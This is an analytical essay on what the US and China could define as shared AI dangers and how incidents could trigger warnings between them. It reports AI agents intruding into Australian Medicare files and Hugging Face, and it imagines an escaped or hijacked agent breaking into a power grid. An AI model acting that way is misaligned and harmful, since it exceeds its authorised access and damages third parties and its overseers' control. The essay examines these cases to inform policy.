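| Elmgren and Koh: danger to life or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response | No |
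| The US proposal of 20 September: a threat to national security | Doubtful, unless the files were unusually sensitive |
| OECD: harm, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Yes, if opening the files broke such a law; otherwise it was at most a hazard |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: a control incident | Probably, if opening the files was "significant" |
| A rule like the 1986 convention: significance for another state | Washington would have decided |

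Only OpenAI could connect the event to its agent, so under every trigger that the case meets, the warning would have had to start with OpenAI and could not have come before August. Only Australia could have raised the alarm in June, by spotting an intruder in its own records, and it apparently didn't.

Al-Sayed thinks the main weakness of the nuclear model is that private companies, rather than governments, run the most advanced AI systems. In arms control, a government that sends a notice is reporting its own actions and understands them. Some of the recent AI intrusions came to light only because the companies reported themselves. She concludes that a warning channel would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. Triolo agrees at least that domestic rules must come first. Both governments would need to require major companies to report serious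 incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

The White House task force's order of 10 October supplies part of this on the American side, but it doesn't settle which official should then warn a foreign government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in governing frontier AI. None is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or holding risk-reduction talks with China. China also divides this work among many bodies. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff on each side. The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's unit for testing AI models, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

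A time limit is useful only if everyone knows when it starts. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Medicare case would probably not meet that law's definition. But if OpenAI had been given 15 days from discovery to notify the Australian government, its notice of 10 September would have been on time only if the company discovered the incident on or after 26 August. If the limit had run from the event, it would have expired on 3 July, before OpenAI knew about the incident.

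A time limit that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because a company that discovers little has little to report. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and check them regularly, but the channel would then depend on fairly detailed regulation in both countries.

### What if nobody knows the cause?

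The following invented case would be harder than the Medicare one. Engineers at a Chinese power company find an intruder in the network that controls a regional grid. The grid is still supplying power. The traffic comes from rented servers in Oregon and moves so fast that the engineers suspect an AI agent. It might be an American laboratory's agent that has escaped from a test, or one that a criminal has hijacked with planted instructions. It might also be an open-weight model run by a gang, or an American intelligence operation.

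Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A definition based on causes would not help much that night. The escaped agent would count as a control incident, the hijacked agent and the gang would count as misuse, and the intelligence operation would not be an accident at all. American officials could not say whether they owed Beijing a warning until they knew which of these had happened, and finding out might take a week. The Chinese government would have to decide within hours whether to cut connections or retaliate.

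Rivals also trust each other's judgment least when it comes to causes. The 2015 pledge between Obama and Xi against commercial hacking depended on the thief's intent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, partly blames this for the pledge's failure, since neither side "trusts the other as arbiter of 'intent'".

A trigger based on effects would depend only on what had happened and where. The two governments could agree, for example, that unauthorised access to the controls of a power grid, a hospital, a bank's payment system or a nuclear command network always justifies contact if there is reason to suspect an AI agent. Beijing could establish this by three in the morning. The difficulty is that the victim, here Beijing, usually sees the effects first, while the evidence about the cause is in the other country.

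An effects trigger therefore has to let the government that sees the effect ask about it, and require the government whose territory the traffic comes from to answer quickly, even if only to say that it doesn't know yet. The 1971 agreement let either side request information about an unexplained nuclear incident. A duty to answer would also avoid relying on the embarrassed government to speak first, as most notification schemes do.

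The cause would then go into a second message. Eurasia Review suggests what a fuller record of such an event should contain: the agent's original task and tools, what it did beyond them, how it was detected and contained, the effects on third parties, and the conditions for resuming the work. Most of this would not be known on the first night. As in the 1986 convention, the sender could mark a cause as "assumed" and correct it later without breaking a promise.

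A trigger based on effects works poorly for near misses. The British test runs did no known harm, but engineers could learn a lot from them. Regular meetings like the naval ones would suit such cases better than an emergency line. Effects also don't show whether AI was involved, which is why the example above needs the words "reason to suspect". Without them, every ordinary break-in at a bank would qualify. Officials will still sometimes call about a human hacker, but that seems a tolerable mistake.

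Espionage is a more serious problem, because an American spy operation inside the Chinese grid would have the same effects as a stray AI agent. Washington could not answer Beijing's question truthfully without exposing the operation. It could lie and blame a laboratory's test, but if Beijing found out, it would not believe the next explanation, even if that one were true. The two governments could exempt their intelligence agencies, but the definition would then depend again on an incident's cause, which Beijing would still have no way to check.

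Even honest warnings would reveal information about deliberate intrusions. If the United States promptly disclosed every stray AI agent, China could infer that an intruder it hadn't been warned about was probably there on purpose. American and Chinese intelligence officials would surely notice this before they approved the wording.

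## Why might states that fear the same dangers still refuse a common list?

Two governments can fear the same danger and still refuse to put it on a common list, because its definition affects whose companies have to change what they do. If misuse includes releasing a model that terrorists could alter, Chinese developers would have to change the most, since nearly all their models are open. If duties apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, American companies would face them first. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very hard for them to act together.

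### Whose companies would have to change?

The American case for counting open-weight release as a danger rests on concern about China as well as the difficulty of recalling a model. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts at least seven Chinese developers whose capable systems are available to anyone in the world. It warns that widespread use of these systems would give Beijing leverage and create security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

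MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. American policy also weakens any demand that China restrict them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value". According to the Center for American Progress, the administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier systems after American technology companies objected to curbs on them. Defenders also use open models. Xiao points out that one from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that had reached Hugging Face.

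A threshold set at the frontier would instead put the burden on the United States. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is about eight months behind the United States. If he is right, duties that began at today's frontier would apply only to American companies for most of a year.

Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" is about more than where to set a threshold. The best argument for his position is that international rules would slow the leader and help everyone else catch up. But in the same Shenzhen speech he said that the technology had "bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His administration has also restricted American companies when it was worried enough,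 as in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models. The United States might therefore give up little by accepting a common list that left each country to choose its own remedies.

American officials say Beijing is no keener to slow down. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." McGuire also expects China to reject any limit on its ability to catch up. Most of this evidence comes from China's rival, though, and the Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal that falls short of a pause but includes "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

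The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for the talks around the start of September. The parties should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington should first prove that any rules bind its own companies, for example through independent audits. CCTV has a point, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to an American company. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That assessment seems too generous while the federal review framework remains secret and voluntary. But in the passage the Center quotes, CCTV doesn't offer audits of Chinese companies in return.

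### Is political unrest an AI danger?

Beijing also wants protection from threats to its political system. The white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, says no country should use information technology to spread disinformation or "instigate color revolutions", Beijing's term for uprisings it blames on foreign support. The Asia Society paper notes that the head of China's internet regulator is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The same official is therefore responsible for both AI safety rules and controlling information.

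The best argument for including such threats is that foreign manipulation can do serious damage without anyone breaking into a computer, and many governments worry about it. But a definition broad enough to satisfy Beijing would probably also cover a Chinese citizen who used a chatbot to write criticism of the Communist Party. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the talks for the research organisation GovAI, thinks the two governments will never agree on censorship. He also points out that "secure and controllable", a phrase Xi used in July, can mean protecting users or protecting China from foreign technology.

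However, the party's concern for its own survival could make it easier to agree on loss of control. The Center for American Progress reasons that a rogue AI system that caused chaos across China would threaten the party's rule, and that Beijing probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory in a hurry. Chinese and American officials might therefore agree on the wording of an entry on loss of control, even if the Americans find China's reasons for supporting it distasteful.

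### The copying accusations

The advisory on distillation that US agencies issued on 8 September soon tested CCTV's distinction between security and competition. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* names the six accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to AP, the agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

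In an April memo, the White House blamed Chinese actors for the copying but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The American position had hardened by September, when the agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

In its denial the next day, China's commerce ministry also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua. It threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms, but said it was still willing to talk. The ministry mostly defended distillation as normal practice and didn't answer the specific allegations about how the Chinese firms got access. The agencies' claim about what the Chinese government knew is only a judgement of likelihood.

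Washington has a reasonable safety argument against the copying. According to the April memo, it strips out security protections, so a copy could have some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But on the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", which is a remark about competition. Beijing could fairly ask whether Washington's concern is safety or competition.

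The two governments could avoid this argument by defining a dangerous model by its abilities and safeguards, wherever it came from. A copy without safeguards that could break into a power grid would then be on the list, and trade officials could argue separately about whether anyone had stolen it.

### What should the talks aim at?

Americans who support talks with China disagree about their purpose, and each purpose requires a different kind of definition. McGuire's long-term aim is an agreement that constrains both countries, which would need thresholds exact enough to enforce. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, but he doesn't expect the first talks to produce such an agreement. He wants to confine the dialogue to safety while applying "maximum pressure" elsewhere, above all through tighter export controls on chips. He estimates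 that this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that if China were far behind and afraid of American models, it would welcome modest limits on them and be more likely to accept and obey limits of its own.

McGuire's best evidence is the Chinese delegation's focus on export controls in Geneva in 2024. He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. But his plan would probably confirm that view, since Beijing already sees American proposals to restrict a capability as "a trap", as Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times. McGuire says any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify, yet he expects a larger American lead to make Beijing afraid of being caught breaking one. He says superior American models would make detection possible, but he doesn't explain how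 they could be used to find out what a Chinese data centre was running. A longer lead would also extend the period in which a frontier threshold applied only to American companies.

Paul Triolo, as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, thinks the two governments could set up a crisis management mechanism and define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. Officials would then know before a crisis which acts the other side considered intolerable. But including model theft would bring the copying dispute into the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

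The technical exchange they prefer would not involve trading concessions. They borrow the idea from Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, while learning something about what the other was doing. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

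This approach doesn't depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, the Americans don't have to believe them, but a detailed conversation will often show whether the officials have thought about it seriously. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons as a model, because both governments would have kept humans in control anyway and negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

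Parallel action may never produce a common definition, since each country can act on its own. Sheehan admits that it may not be enough. The exchanges could also reveal weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, recommends talks partly because they help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and perhaps how to "exploit" them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That argument may persuade American sceptics, but it could also make Chinese officials wary of talks.

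The R Street Institute opposes enforceable limits and would also rule out "verifiable metrics". On that view, the United States could agree to a list of dangers but not to a measurable threshold for any of them.

CNAS challenges all these approaches. It acknowledges that any capable model without adequate safeguards poses some dangers, but argues that the most serious ones come from China's party-state system, which builds AI and uses it for military power, cyber operations, censorship and economic control. If that is right, a common list would omit the main danger, because Beijing will not sign a text that names its own government as the threat.

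CNAS's strongest argument is that a safer model can make a hostile government more effective. A surveillance system that never disobeys its operators may be worse for the people it watches. CNAS also cites a US government evaluation from September 2025, which found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That figure supports a different point about weak safeguards, and the evaluation is more than a year old.

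Kimmel concedes much of the hawks' case but still sees a point in cooperating on other dangers. Washington can counter some threats on its own and still discuss with Beijing the risks that affect both countries. The CNAS recommendations are compatible with this, since they concern American testing, warnings and cooperation with allies. CNAS also wants to judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones. That standard could provide a neutral threshold if it were applied to American models as well.

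### Who could agree on a definition?

Even governments that wanted a common definition might have nobody able to negotiate it. The Asia Society paper calls this the "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who understand how to test frontier models often lack the power to make decisions, while the officials with that power lack the expertise.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the deepest testing expertise in government, but companies submit their models voluntarily and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

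An executive order issued that month gave security agencies the lead in creating a classified test of cyber capabilities to determine which models qualify for special review. The secrecy is understandable, since a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can do. But it means that American negotiators might know exactly what their government considers a dangerous model and be unable to tell the Chinese.

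China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad, but it lacks the technical staff and doesn't rank high enough to direct the security and planning agencies.

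This gap helps explain why a summit announcement may produce no results, but it can't explain why a government would refuse a list. The Asia Society paper treats mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental. The gap also varies by danger. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top secret setting since April 2024, so the government already has experienced testers for that danger within a national security agency.

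### Countries outside the two powers

A list written in Washington and Beijing would affect countries that had no part in it. In its white paper, China complains that "a handful of countries" restrict developing countries' peaceful use of technology in the name of nonproliferation. It wants the UN to lead on AI governance and rejects rules made by blocs as a substitute for universal ones. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also warns against a closed club of technological powers and wants the Global South included, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She adds that China would not accept risk frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

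The fear of losing access has some basis. Anthropic let about 150 organisations in 15 countries use its Mythos model to strengthen their defences, which left institutions in most countries without it. In June, the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, which gave other governments a new reason to consider Chinese open models, according to the Asia Society paper. If a common list treated open-weight release as misuse, a hospital or bank in a poor country could lose the best model it can afford to run.

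But poor countries may also be the least able to recover from an AI-enabled attack. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed a similar objection by combining its restrictions with a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI list could come with a promise of defensive tools, though neither power has offered this as part of a list.

These objections come mainly from China, which has its own interest in them because its companies supply many of the open models. Xi has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, while the United States has rejected regulation of AI through international bodies, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Developing countries don't all side with China. India joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies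 on 15 November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

### Which danger meets the least resistance?

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue from 1 to 5 on how feasible progress was and how much it would reduce serious risks. One group consisted of seven former American officials who had taken part in US-China talks under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other of six people involved in Track II work on AI safety.

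The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the four leading topics were AI-enabled threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Three of the four concern misuse wholly or in part.

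This evidence is suggestive but weak. Kimmel found the participants through professional connections and referrals, and the groups are so small that changing one former official's rating from 2 to 5 would have raised that group's average by more than 0.4 points. The officials were all American, so they could only guess what Beijing would accept. The experts also rated topics for discussion, and two governments can usefully discuss bioweapons without agreeing on what counts as misuse.

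Other sources, including two Chinese experts, roughly agree. One of them, Teng, tells China Daily that cooperation can be limited to shared risks and is "not a concession".

| Source | Misuse by non-state actors | AI-enabled cyber attack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimmel's poll | Prominent among the leading topics | Former officials favoured repairing software flaws | Not among the leading topics |
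| Xiao | The most promising area | A starting point, as a form of misuse | Some room for agreement on testing and incident reports |
| Teng, in China Daily | Attacks by non-state actors | Cybercrime and the protection of infrastructure | Not named, though he includes safety testing |
| Asia Society | Biosecurity misuse among the first steps | Among the first steps, but sensitive | Only in the most optimistic scenario |
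| MacCarthy and Schonander | Help with weapons, on the initial list | On the initial list | Failures of reliability, and techniques for keeping models contained |

Misuse therefore seems to meet the least resistance, especially misuse involving biological weapons. On cyber attacks, the two governments would find it easier to agree about crime and repair than about anything that would affect their own hackers. Xiao suggests that social questions such as protecting children may be even easier to agree on than misuse, because they are less politically sensitive.

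Of the three dangers, loss of control got the worst initial reception. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as an academic concern, four participants told the Los Angeles Times. Daniel Remler, a member of the American delegation, doubts that China was really so uninterested, since its engineers follow American research closely.

By 2026, some Chinese experts were taking the danger more seriously. AI Safety in China reports that a leading foreign policy institute in Beijing warned in May that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Three Americans who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April to discuss the subject write in *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) that they came back convinced there was a basis for structured talks. But they had gone there to argue for such talks, and their short account doesn't name any Chinese official who agreed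 with them.
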